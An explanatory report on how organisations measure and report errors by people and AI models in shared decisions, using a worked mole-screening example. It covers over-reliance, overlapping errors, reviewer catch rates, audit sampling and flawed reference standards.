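# Measuring and Reporting Human and Machine Errors in AI-Assisted Decisions

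## What counts as an error when people and AI decide together?

Banks, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which scan needs a second look, whom to release and who qualifies for a benefit. Either the person or the AI can be wrong, as when a model misses a tumour or a doctor dismisses one that the model found. Measuring these errors means estimating how often each kind occurs, and reporting them means telling someone who can act on them. Aviation and medicine ran reporting systems for human mistakes well before AI arrived, but AI adds a second source of mistakes, which are not easy to distinguish from human ones.

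An AI decision system consists of the model, the people who use or overrule it, and the procedure that turns their judgements into a decision. Singapore's data protection commission, PDPC, sorts such systems into three arrangements in its model framework for AI governance. With a human "in the loop", the AI advises and a person decides, as when a doctor chooses from a list of possible diagnoses. With a human "over the loop", the AI decides and a person supervises and can overrule it. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton gives the example of a bank whose model blocks a credit card on suspicion of fraud and whose employees can quickly reverse the block. With the human "out of the loop", the AI decides alone. According to PDPC, the ride-hailing company Grab allocates trips this way because its model handles more than 5,000 a minute, too many for people to review.

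Real systems shift between these arrangements. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody but frequently followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this "quasi-automation" and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were fully automated. Other systems shift by design. In a Utah pilot described in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check an AI's prescription renewals in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000.

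"AI advice" is also easy to define too narrowly. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated even if the system only writes a summary for the officer who decides. That seems right for studying errors, since a summary that omits the decisive fact can mislead as badly as a wrong recommendation.

### A worked example: 1,000 moles

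Calling a decision wrong requires a reference standard, which is whatever people treat as the right answer. For a suspicious mole, the usual standard is a biopsy. Debevoise & Plimpton use mole-checking to discuss disagreements between doctors and machines. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and a model finds 90 of the cancers but also flags 90 healthy moles. Statisticians lay out these counts in a confusion table.

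| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the mole | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model's errors are the 10 cancers it misses (false negatives) and the 90 healthy moles it flags (false positives). Recall is the share of cancers that the model flags (90 out of 100, or 0.90). Precision is the share of flagged moles that are cancerous (90 out of 180, or 0.50). Accuracy is the share of all moles that the model gets right (90 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 0.90).

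A model that never flags a mole gets all 900 healthy moles right and all 100 cancers wrong, so its accuracy is also 0.90. Its recall is zero, so it is useless for finding cancer, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from a model that finds nine cancers in ten.

The tie arises because accuracy weights all errors equally, even though a false positive here leads to a minor biopsy and a false negative can lead to a death. If one missed cancer is as bad as *k* needless biopsies, the total harm from errors is 10*k* + 90 for the model, 100*k* for never flagging a mole, and 900 for sending every mole for biopsy. At *k* = 1 the first two are equal, which is the tie in accuracy. For any *k* between 1 and 81 the model is the best of the three, and above 81 it would be better to biopsy every mole. There is no agreed value for *k*, and it varies with the procedure. Debevoise & Plimpton point out that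 a breast biopsy is more invasive, painful and costly than shaving off a mole, so false positives weigh more in mammography. This is a good reason to publish the two error counts separately and let readers apply their own weights.

One in ten is also a high share of cancers. NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the National Health Service in England, notes that only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in the UK turn out to be skin cancer. If the model still catches nine cancers in ten and wrongly flags one healthy mole in ten, then among 1,000 moles at the 6% rate it finds 54 cancers, misses 6 and raises 94 false alarms. The model has not changed, and its recall and accuracy both stay at 0.90, but its precision drops from 0.50 to about 0.36 because fewer of the moles are cancers. The model that never flags anything now has a higher accuracy, 0.94.

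### Advice and response

The confusion table describes the model alone. When a dermatologist makes the final decision, she can accept or reject each piece of the model's advice, which may be right or wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. In the original example, the model gives right advice on 900 moles and wrong advice on 100. Suppose the dermatologist responds as follows.

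| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (900) | 880, decision right | 20, decision wrong (under-reliance) |
| Wrong advice (100) | 70, decision wrong (over-reliance) | 30, decision right |

The system as a whole now makes 90 errors, against the model's 100, so she has improved it a little. She overrode the model 50 times, correcting 30 errors and introducing 20. The number of overrides doesn't show whether they helped, and a colleague who also made 50 could easily have made matters worse. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests both override frequency and error detection rate as indicators of how well oversight works. The error detection rate is the better one to watch, and hers is 30%, because she caught 30 of the model's 100 wrong recommendations.

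The type of error matters as well. Her 20 wrong rejections left tumours in place if most were of correct cancer flags, but led to needless biopsies if most were of correct all-clears.

Rates of over- and under-reliance depend heavily on the denominator. Her over-reliance rate of 70% is a share of the wrong advice she received, and her under-reliance rate of about 2% is a share of the right advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of people answered questions with AI help. Under-reliance occurred in 3.9% of the cases where the AI could have helped, and over-reliance in 1.7% of the cases where the people had started out correct. Over-reliance rose well above that average, to more than 10%, when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

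A stricter definition of over-reliance also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. A dermatologist who already wrongly believes a mole is harmless, and then sees a model call it harmless too, has accepted wrong advice without being swayed by it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used simpler definitions, which compare only the advice with the final decision, and another ten also took account of the person's initial judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching away from a right answer after wrong advice, and its counterpart as keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. The stricter definition gives better evidence that the advice influenced the decision, but a workplace that doesn't record first opinions can use only the broader one. Of the 22 experiments, 20 tested lay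 people or crowd workers, so it is unclear how far their results apply to professionals.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of chatbots for community health workers, argues that over-reliance is worse than rejecting correct answers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The argument is persuasive as long as the fallback is sound. It is weaker for the mole clinic, where rejecting a correct flag leaves a cancer untreated, and weaker still if the clinic has replaced its second human reader with the model.

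The four combinations fit best when the AI advises and a person decides. When the AI decides and a person supervises, the supervisor accepts a decision by doing nothing, so the record is the same whether they checked and agreed or weren't paying attention. When the AI decides alone, there is no human response to classify, and every model error is an error of the whole system.

### Error, near miss, incident and harm

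An error is a mismatch with the reference standard. It is distinct from harm to people, such as injury, delayed treatment or a wrongly refused benefit, and either can occur without the other.

Medicine has worked on this vocabulary for longer than AI governance has. The WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) illustrates its terms with the example of a nurse who connects the wrong unit of blood for a transfusion. This is a near miss if someone notices before the blood flows, a no-harm incident if the blood flows but happens to be compatible, and a harmful incident if the blood is incompatible and the patient dies. The US National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) defines a near miss as any act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not, whether because of chance, prevention or mitigation, so the compatible transfusion would also be a near miss.

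The same disagreement exists in AI. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, whose definitions many governments borrow, uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that plausibly could. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm" events, according to a comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Laws mostly define narrower categories of serious incident. Below, a near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not, and an incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. Counts from sources that also include near misses will be larger for that reason alone.

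In the mole clinic, a model that classifies a melanoma as harmless has made an error. If the dermatologist distrusts the result and removes the mole before anyone is hurt, the case is a near miss worth knowing about. If the patient instead goes home and returns a year later with a spreading cancer, it is an incident.

Error rates can differ widely depending on the stage at which they are measured. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an audit of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, or 7.8%, and 67 of those recommendations, more than half, appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the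 AI. A count of harmful outputs alone would have made the system look dangerous, but the trial results alone would not have shown how much harmful advice reached the notes. The audit's findings still matter after the trial, because 14 days is a short time in which to see the effects of a missed diagnosis.

Correct outputs can also lead to harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a model whose referral threshold sends a clinic more patients than it can see. If a flawless mole-checker flags 100 cancers in one week at a hospital that can treat 40 a week, 20 patients wait until the third week, and so does anyone with a more urgent tumour who joins the back of the queue. A record of model errors would be empty, but the system, which includes the procedure for handling flags, would have failed these patients.

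Errors can be hard to count even when people agree on the definitions. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model used in separate deployments. If a software update makes the mole-checker miss the same kind of melanoma in 30 clinics, that could be counted as one software fault or as at least 30 missed diagnoses.

### Measuring and reporting

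Measuring an error rate requires all the decisions or a fair sample of them. The EDPS checklist proposes auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for instance 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. Negative outcomes are essential because all ten of the model's missed cancers are among the 820 moles it did not flag, so an auditor who reviews only flagged cases will never find one. Even a random 10% of all 1,000 logs would contain only one missed cancer on average, and none about a third of the time, so measuring rare errors takes a larger sample.

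Reporting starts with a single event that somebody noticed. If a dermatologist tells the manufacturer that its model missed an obvious melanoma, the manufacturer can investigate the failure and perhaps fix it before the next patient arrives. A published miss rate of 10 in 100 cancers would not identify the image that the model got wrong. But a single report cannot show whether the failure is common, and often cannot establish its cause. WHO cautions that 1,000 reports in a database may amount to opinions from 1,000 staff members, each given within minutes of the event.

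Calculating an error rate requires both a count of errors and an exposure denominator, such as the number of times a device was used. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, in which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. These percentages are shares of the reports and do not measure the risk to a patient, because the reports lack an exposure denominator. Trends in the number of reports have the same weakness. As'ad, in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, observes that hospital leaders who see near-miss reports rise cannot tell whether safety is getting worse or staff are reporting more. If a clinic logs 12 near misses one year and 24 the next, it may have become more dangerous, seen twice as many patients, or persuaded its staff to report near misses they previously left out.

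## Why record the errors of both the person and the model?

Sebin and Karaman Sebin observe that most evaluations of healthcare AI measure only the model. Recording the doctors' errors as well takes time and loses some goodwill. The best reason to do it is that harm to patients depends on how the two sets of errors overlap, which a record of the model's errors alone cannot show.

### Overlapping errors

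In the earlier example, a model checks 1,000 moles, 100 of them cancerous. It misses 10 cancers and wrongly flags 90 healthy moles. This time, a dermatologist also examines every mole, without seeing the model's output. She makes the same number of each kind of error as the model, and the clinic biopsies any mole that either of them flags.

If their errors are independent, the cancers the model misses are no harder for her than any others. She then misses one in ten of the model's 10 missed cancers, so both miss only 1. False alarms go up, because a healthy mole now avoids a biopsy only if both readers clear it. They both clear 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the 900 healthy moles, or 729, and the other 171 go for biopsy. But if both readers miss the same 8 cancers, the second reader has helped 2 patients instead of 9.

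| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 90 |
| Dermatologist alone | 10 | 90 |
| Biopsy if either flags, independent errors | 1 | 171 |
| Biopsy if either flags, 8 shared misses | 8 | 171 |

Each reader's error rates are the same in the last two rows, so the clinic can't use them to work out which row it is in. For that, it needs to know who was wrong about each mole. Which row it is in could easily change its decision. If errors are independent, adding the dermatologist is worthwhile as long as one missed cancer is worse than 9 needless biopsies. If both readers miss the same 8 cancers, one missed cancer has to be worse than about 40 needless biopsies.

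Real overlaps seem to fall between these extremes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to people and AI models, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people got 62.5% right, and one of the models got 65.3%. The panels were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. Someone who always knew which to believe when they disagreed would have scored 78%.

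Researchers usually summarise overlap with a statistic that corrects for chance. One of these, error consistency, starts from the share of cases on which both readers are right or both are wrong:

error consistency = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

For the 100 cancers, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Independent readers agree at exactly this rate, so they score 0. Readers who share 8 misses are both right on 88 cancers and both wrong on 8, so they agree on 96 and score (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78.

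Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, point out that this ignores which wrong answers the readers give. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options in a multiple-choice exam probably share a misunderstanding, whereas two who choose different wrong options may just be guessing. Their measure, misclassification agreement, looks only at the cases both readers got wrong and measures how often they gave the same wrong answer, with the same correction for chance. Suppose a clinic sorts growths into melanoma, less dangerous cancer and harmless, and both readers misread the same 20 melanomas, each calling 10 harmless and 10 less dangerous cancer. They would be expected to agree on half by chance. If they agree on 16, misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A high value is bad for a clinic because matching wrong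 answers look like confirmation and don't prompt the second look that a disagreement would.

The measure works only for decisions with at least three possible answers. In a yes/no decision, two readers who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so the original mole clinic should use error consistency.

Xu and colleagues compared errors in image recognition and found that two models tended to make the most similar errors, and a person and a model the least similar. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern, with an error correlation of 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between people and a model. These results favour having a person, rather than a second model, check a model's work, at least where the two checkers are about equally accurate. Xu and colleagues instead treat human-like errors as a sign that a model deserves trust. That may be reasonable for a model that works alone,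 but a model that fails on exactly the same cases as a doctor can't protect her from her mistakes. Xu and colleagues also caution that measures of error similarity may be unreliable for nearly perfect systems, which make few errors to compare.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) show in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if two parties' errors correlate too strongly, no rule based on their answers and confidence can be more accurate than the better party alone. In their example, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time probably cannot gain from such a rule at a correlation of 0.80, but can at 0.40. The result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't rule out the clinic's either-flags policy, which produces more errors in total (172 instead of 100, if errors are independent) but misses fewer cancers.

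A clinic would also have to measure the overlap again after each AI upgrade. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses a worker and an AI whose information partly overlaps. A worker who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation counts the shared evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make the team less accurate.

### Can reviewers catch the model's errors?

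The dermatologist above worked without seeing the model's output. In most workplaces the reviewer sees it, but she can still miss its errors. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) covers an event where Raj Ratwani, who directs a human-factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, disputed the assumption, common among managers, that reviewers will catch these errors. He said that when physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, 75% missed an error.

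Ratwani's 75% figure probably comes from a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the diabetic ketoacidosis error, so 75% missed it. Across all four errors, the average physician missed about two thirds, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. One physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without edits, and 90% said they trusted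 the AI's performance.

The simulation used a small sample of twenty physicians, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. Physicians might take more care in practice. But people tend to check less closely when errors are rare, so physicians might take less care if faulty drafts are less common in practice than in the simulation, where they made up more than a fifth of the drafts.

Earlier experiments with other tools support the same conclusion. In a randomised study that ran from April 2022 to January 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time unaided. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if it came with an explanation. Deliberately biased models,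 such as one that predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The explanations were heatmaps that showed which parts of the X-ray the model relied on. They made the bias visible in principle, but did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

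Reviewers in these studies did catch some errors, so review has value. But if the mole clinic's reviewer catches only a third of the model's 10 missed cancers, six or seven patients still go home untreated, and the clinic won't know this unless it measures her catch rate. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommends testing people and AI together, and including cases where the AI performs badly. In its test of 462 nursing students and nurses, neither the people nor the algorithm did better in every case.

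### Faults that repeat

A tired doctor's mistake usually affects one patient, while a fault in a model can recur in similar cases. Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI governance at Duke Health, said at the same event as Ratwani that an AI error can reach many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it.

In a recent example from recruitment, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to find applicants with police experience, who could take a shorter training course. Gizmodo's *AI tool reportedly sent ICE recruits into the field without proper training* reports that the tool selected anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reports that they were assigned four weeks of online training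 instead of the eight-week in-person course that recruits without experience normally took. Both outlets rely on unnamed officials who spoke to NBC News and did not know how many recruits the error affected.

Early records are therefore more useful for a model than for a person. In the earlier example, a software update makes the mole-checker miss one kind of melanoma in 30 clinics. If each clinic sees one such case a month, the mole-checker will have failed to flag 30 cases when the error is fixed after a month, and 360 when it is fixed after a year. With so few cases at each clinic, the pattern would be hard to spot without pooling records.

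Overrides can provide the earliest warning of a fault in the model. If dermatologists in several clinics keep rejecting the model's all-clear on the same kind of mole, and biopsies prove them right, they have found the fault before it harmed anyone. A register of wrong final diagnoses would contain none of these cases, because the final diagnoses were correct.

People repeat errors too, especially if they trained together or follow the same flawed guideline, so they differ from models only in degree. The difference still matters because a manufacturer can correct a model everywhere at once, while retraining the doctors at 30 clinics takes much longer.

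### The human baseline

A model that misses 10 of every 100 cancers is better than doctors who miss 20 but worse than doctors who miss 5. Without the doctors' miss rate, nobody can tell whether the model is an improvement. In the patient-message simulation, every physician worked from AI drafts, so the study cannot show how many errors they would have made writing their own replies.

Studies that include a human baseline can be much more informative because they show how people's errors change when they use AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against people who do not respond to debt lawsuits. Reviewers checked whether the creditor's paperwork met the legal requirements, with and without an AI assistant. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address with the assistant, and worked 24% to 34% faster.

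A baseline can also prevent people from blaming the AI for errors that doctors would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 physicians conduct 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of unassisted consultations and 74.6% of assisted ones. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, and physicians who could not see its wrong suggestion still matched it 38.8% of the time. On these figures, about 70% of the apparent over-reliance consisted of errors physicians would have made without seeing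 the AI's suggestion. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the AI misled physicians, if at all.

Unassisted physicians in this study could not look anything up, which probably makes the AI look better by comparison. A fair comparison would give them the references they normally use. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

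An organisation should compare the performance of staff using AI with that of the model alone, as well as with that of unaided staff. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. An organisation that compares the team only with unaided staff could miss that the model does better alone. It should also measure how well its staff perform before it introduces the AI, because once everyone uses the tool, it can observe unaided work only by taking the tool away from some of them.

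### When the person and the model disagree

Debevoise & Plimpton argue that many rules on human oversight wrongly imply that the machine is at fault whenever a person disagrees with it. The rules their essay criticizes include the EU's data protection law, its AI Act (then still a proposal) and a non-binding US blueprint. As a criticism of the law, their argument is somewhat overstated. Lawmakers can grant a right to human review without assuming that the reviewer is always correct, and someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their case even if this doesn't reduce errors.

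The argument is much stronger for records. In the earlier example, the dermatologist who saw the model's advice overrode it 50 times, 20 of them wrongly. A log that treats every override as a model error would record 50 model errors and no human ones. Twenty of those would be her errors, and the log would omit the 70 wrong recommendations she accepted. A manufacturer that retrained the model on this log would train it to repeat her mistakes.

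Debevoise & Plimpton prefer to settle disagreements in a way that suits the decision. For moles, they suggest the either-flags rule. For mammograms, where false alarms do more harm, they describe a workflow from a study in *The Lancet*. If the model rates a scan as likely to show cancer, a radiologist reads it without knowing the model's result. If she calls it normal, the system alerts her to the conflict, and she or a colleague looks again before making the final decision. This workflow also produces a useful record, because it captures her judgement before she learns the model's result.

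Recording errors assumes that there is a right answer, but for some decisions nobody can observe one. If a bank rejects a loan application, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Even with perfect foresight, the right decision would depend on how much risk the bank wants to take. Debevoise & Plimpton also cite an example from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, in which an algorithm scores two transplant candidates at 9.542 and 9.541. If a doctor prefers the second candidate, it isn't clear that either the doctor or the algorithm has made a mistake.

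For such decisions, a count of who was "wrong" would be largely made up. An organisation can still record the disagreement, each side's reasons and which side prevailed. It can also count factual mistakes. A loan officer who misreads an applicant's income has made an error whatever one thinks of the final decision, and so has a hiring tool that mistakes a compliance officer for a police officer.

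### Cost and accountability

Recording errors takes some of the time that AI was supposed to save, but an organisation needs an error count to know whether a tool saves time overall. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. The tool saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. An organisation that times the work but doesn't count the errors cannot calculate this limit.

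Records can also show when checking is no longer worth the effort. In another of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours, so checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model has reached that level, someone has to check about 350 drafts and find no errors. That is a lot of work, but it doesn't need to be repeated until the model or the task changes.

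The objection is stronger if the extra work falls on the person who disagrees with the AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, found that requiring people to correct the AI errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If a dermatologist has to fill in a form only when she overrides the model, the form may increase over-reliance. It would be better to log agreements and overrides automatically and have someone else audit a sample.

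A doctor's errors should be measured even though she is accountable for the diagnosis she signs. Accountability may make people more careful, but there is little reason to think that it eliminates over-reliance on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the tendency to over-rely on automated output appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Cadets are training for jobs with heavy responsibility, but they differ from the public in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to accountability alone.

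Holding people accountable fairly also depends on measurement. Error records can protect staff, even though staff may fear the records will be used against them. If a physician approves an AI-drafted message that mistakes a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, and nobody has measured how often her colleagues miss the same error, she is likely to look negligent. If 15 out of 20 of her colleagues miss it, the hospital has good reason to change how it uses the drafts, because disciplining her would leave the next physician just as likely to miss it.

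## How can errors be measured when the right answer is uncertain?

The most direct way to measure an error rate is to draw a random sample of decisions, establish the right answer for each, and count the mismatches. An auditor who records both the model's output and the final decision can check both against the same answer. Suppose the auditor checks 400 decisions and finds 20 errors, or 5%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 3% and 7%. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of decisions, so 400 checks are about as informative for a hospital that makes a million decisions a year as for one that makes 20,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

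An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is 1%, a random sample of 300 decisions still has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. The formula above would wrongly give a margin of zero for such a sample, and it is unreliable whenever errors are rare. For 3 errors in 300, it gives a range from just below zero to 2.1%, while an exact calculation gives roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a paper on content moderation, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) warn that the usual intervals are too narrow for systems that are right about 99% of the time.

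Auditors often want to check a larger share of unusual decisions, such as overrides, and they can if they weight the results by how common each kind of decision is. The dermatologist in the earlier example overrode the model on 5% of moles, so over 10,000 moles she would override it 500 times and accept its advice 9,500 times. Suppose an auditor checks 200 cases of each kind and finds 80 errors among the overrides and 15 among the acceptances. Adding these up gives 95 errors in 400 cases, or 24%, which is far too high because overrides make up half the sample but only 5% of the decisions. The weighted estimate is 500 × 0.40 + 9,500 × 0.075, or about 910 errors in 10,000 decisions (9.1%).

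### When the reference standard is wrong

These calculations assume that the reviewers know the right answer. Suppose that a model errs in 2% of yes/no decisions, and that the reviewers who audit it misjudge 3% of cases, independently of the model. In 10,000 decisions, the model makes 200 errors. The reviewers spot 194 of them, but they also mark 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions as wrong. The audit therefore records 488 errors, or 4.9%, which is more than twice the true rate, and about 60% of those recorded errors are the reviewers' mistakes.

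If *m* is the model's error rate and *r* the reviewers', then

measured rate = *m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*r*

and so *m* = (measured rate − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*). An organisation that knows *r* can use this to correct its audit, but the correction is fragile. With a measured rate of 4.9%, the formula gives a model error rate of about 2.0% if the reviewers err in 3% of cases, 2.5% if they err in 2.5%, and 1.5% if they err in 3.5%. Reviewer errors also mask progress. If the model's true error rate halves to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 4.9% to 3.9%.

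The problem gets worse as models improve, because reviewer mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded errors. With the same reviewers, a model that errs in 10% of cases would have a measured error rate of 12.4%, and only about a fifth of the recorded errors would be reviewer mistakes.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied both the problems and the reference solutions. At first the researchers thought that the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had got several problems wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in all of these cases the agent's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Even the remaining failure is debatable, because the researchers acknowledge that the intended solution stretches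 the wording of the question.

After the final runs, they also discovered that two questions left some conventions open, and they adjusted the answer key to accept the agents' choices. That seems fair, but it is safer to settle conventions before seeing any answers, because it is easy to be generous to an answer that looks clever.

Rechecking only the cases where a model disagrees with the answer key can only raise its score, because wrong answers that match a wrong key are never rechecked. This matters little for the physics problems, where most answers were numbers that an agent was unlikely to match by chance. It matters much more in yes/no decisions, where a wrong model and a wrong reviewer always give the same answer. An audit of such decisions should therefore also recheck a random sample of the agreements, preferably with a reviewer who has seen neither answer.

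Reviewers who share a model's blind spots can underestimate its error rate. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases, and its reviewers learned from the same flawed guideline. If they overlook half its errors and never reject a correct decision, they will measure an error rate of 1%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fewer appeals succeed if the people who hear them also share the misunderstanding, so appeals won't reveal the problem either. They suggest using a more diverse set of evaluators and test cases chosen to be difficult, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

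Errors often share a cause. In the physics test, an agent using the model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through to later ones. If a single fault accounts for 15 of the 20 errors in an audit of 400 decisions, 5% is still a fair estimate of the error rate during the audit period. But it is a poor forecast, because the rate should drop to a little over 1% once someone fixes the fault.

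### When experts disagree

An organisation can estimate how often its reviewers err by having two of them judge the same cases separately. If each errs independently in 3% of yes/no cases, they will disagree on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%, of cases, so the organisation can infer the 3% error rate from the disagreement rate. It can also use the majority judgement of three such reviewers, which is wrong in only about 0.3% of cases. This would lower the measured error rate of the model whose true error rate is 2% from 4.9% to 2.3%.

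A panel of reviewers corrects only the mistakes its members make independently. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a label's reliability, roughly whether the same case would get the same label again, from its validity, or whether it captures what people care about. Three doctors who follow the same outdated guideline may give the same label every time and still be wrong. The paper also cites evidence that labels can be unreliable, varying substantially with who assigns them, in what context and under what instructions. A company's measured error rate may therefore change when it hires new raters or rewrites its instructions, even if the model and its users stay the same.

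Experts may also disagree because a case is borderline. Two competent dermatologists can differ on whether a mole is suspicious enough to remove, and two moderators on whether a comment is abusive. A majority vote settles these cases, but it hides how much the error rate depends on them. Suppose a panel of three experts reviews 400 decisions. They agree on 360 and find 9 of those wrong. They split on the other 40, and the majority finds 11 of those wrong. By majority vote, the error rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%. But in every split case at least one expert judged the decision right and at least one judged it wrong, so the rate could be as low as 9 out of 400 (2%) or as high as 49 out of 400 (12%). This range is much wider than the sampling margin of 2 points. Publishing the results for unanimous and split cases separately would be more informative than publishing 5% alone.

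Guerdan, Wu and colleagues also describe a method that treats the experts' decision as the right answer when experts consistently agree, and uses the recorded outcome otherwise. This could be sensible for training a model, but it is a bad way to measure human errors because it never counts the experts as wrong when they consistently agree.

### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Organisations can avoid some arguments between experts by waiting to see whether, for example, a borrower defaults or a defendant is arrested again. But these outcomes are often proxies for something harder to observe. A borrower may default because of a natural disaster, which is little evidence that the loan officer misjudged their reliability.

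Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, show how a poor proxy can make good human judgement look like under-reliance. Risk tools commonly rate young defendants as high-risk because youth predicts re-arrest. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they regard young people as less culpable. If re-arrest is the reference standard, releasing a young defendant who is later re-arrested counts as a mistake, even if the judge understood the risk and thought it worth taking. Re-arrest is also a flawed measure of crime, because police arrest some people without good reason and many crimes go undetected.

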